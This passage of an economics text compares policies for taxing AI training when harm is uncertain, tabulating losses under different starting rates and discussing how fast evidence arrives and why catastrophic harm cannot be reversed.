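| Policy | Total gain if harm is 0 | Total gain if harm is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for ten years | −125 | 375 | 125 |
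| 2 for ten years | −20 | 180 | 80 |
| 2 for one year, then the right rate | −2 | 468 | 233 |
| 5 for one year, then the right rate | −12.5 | 487.5 | 237.5 |

Starting at 2 instead of 5 cuts the loss from a needless tax from 12.5 to 2 and raises the average loss by only 4.5. Revising the rate matters far more than where it starts. If learning took five years, the low start would raise the average loss by 22.5, so starting low makes most sense when evidence will come soon or when a needless tax would do lasting damage, such as driving developers abroad. Developers who expect the rate to rise may also hurry to train models before it does.

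Evidence about frequent harms, such as fraud or hacking, could plausibly arrive within a few years. Society would learn much less about a rare disaster from years without one. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, ten such years would lower the probability that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 13%. Their ideal tax starts high because some sectors could never undo the harm, and it eventually falls towards zero if society learns about the danger faster than the technology grows. The case for starting low assumes that the authority can correct an error in either direction. It can lower a needless tax and let developers restart the training runs it delayed, but it cannot reverse a catastrophe by raising the rate later.
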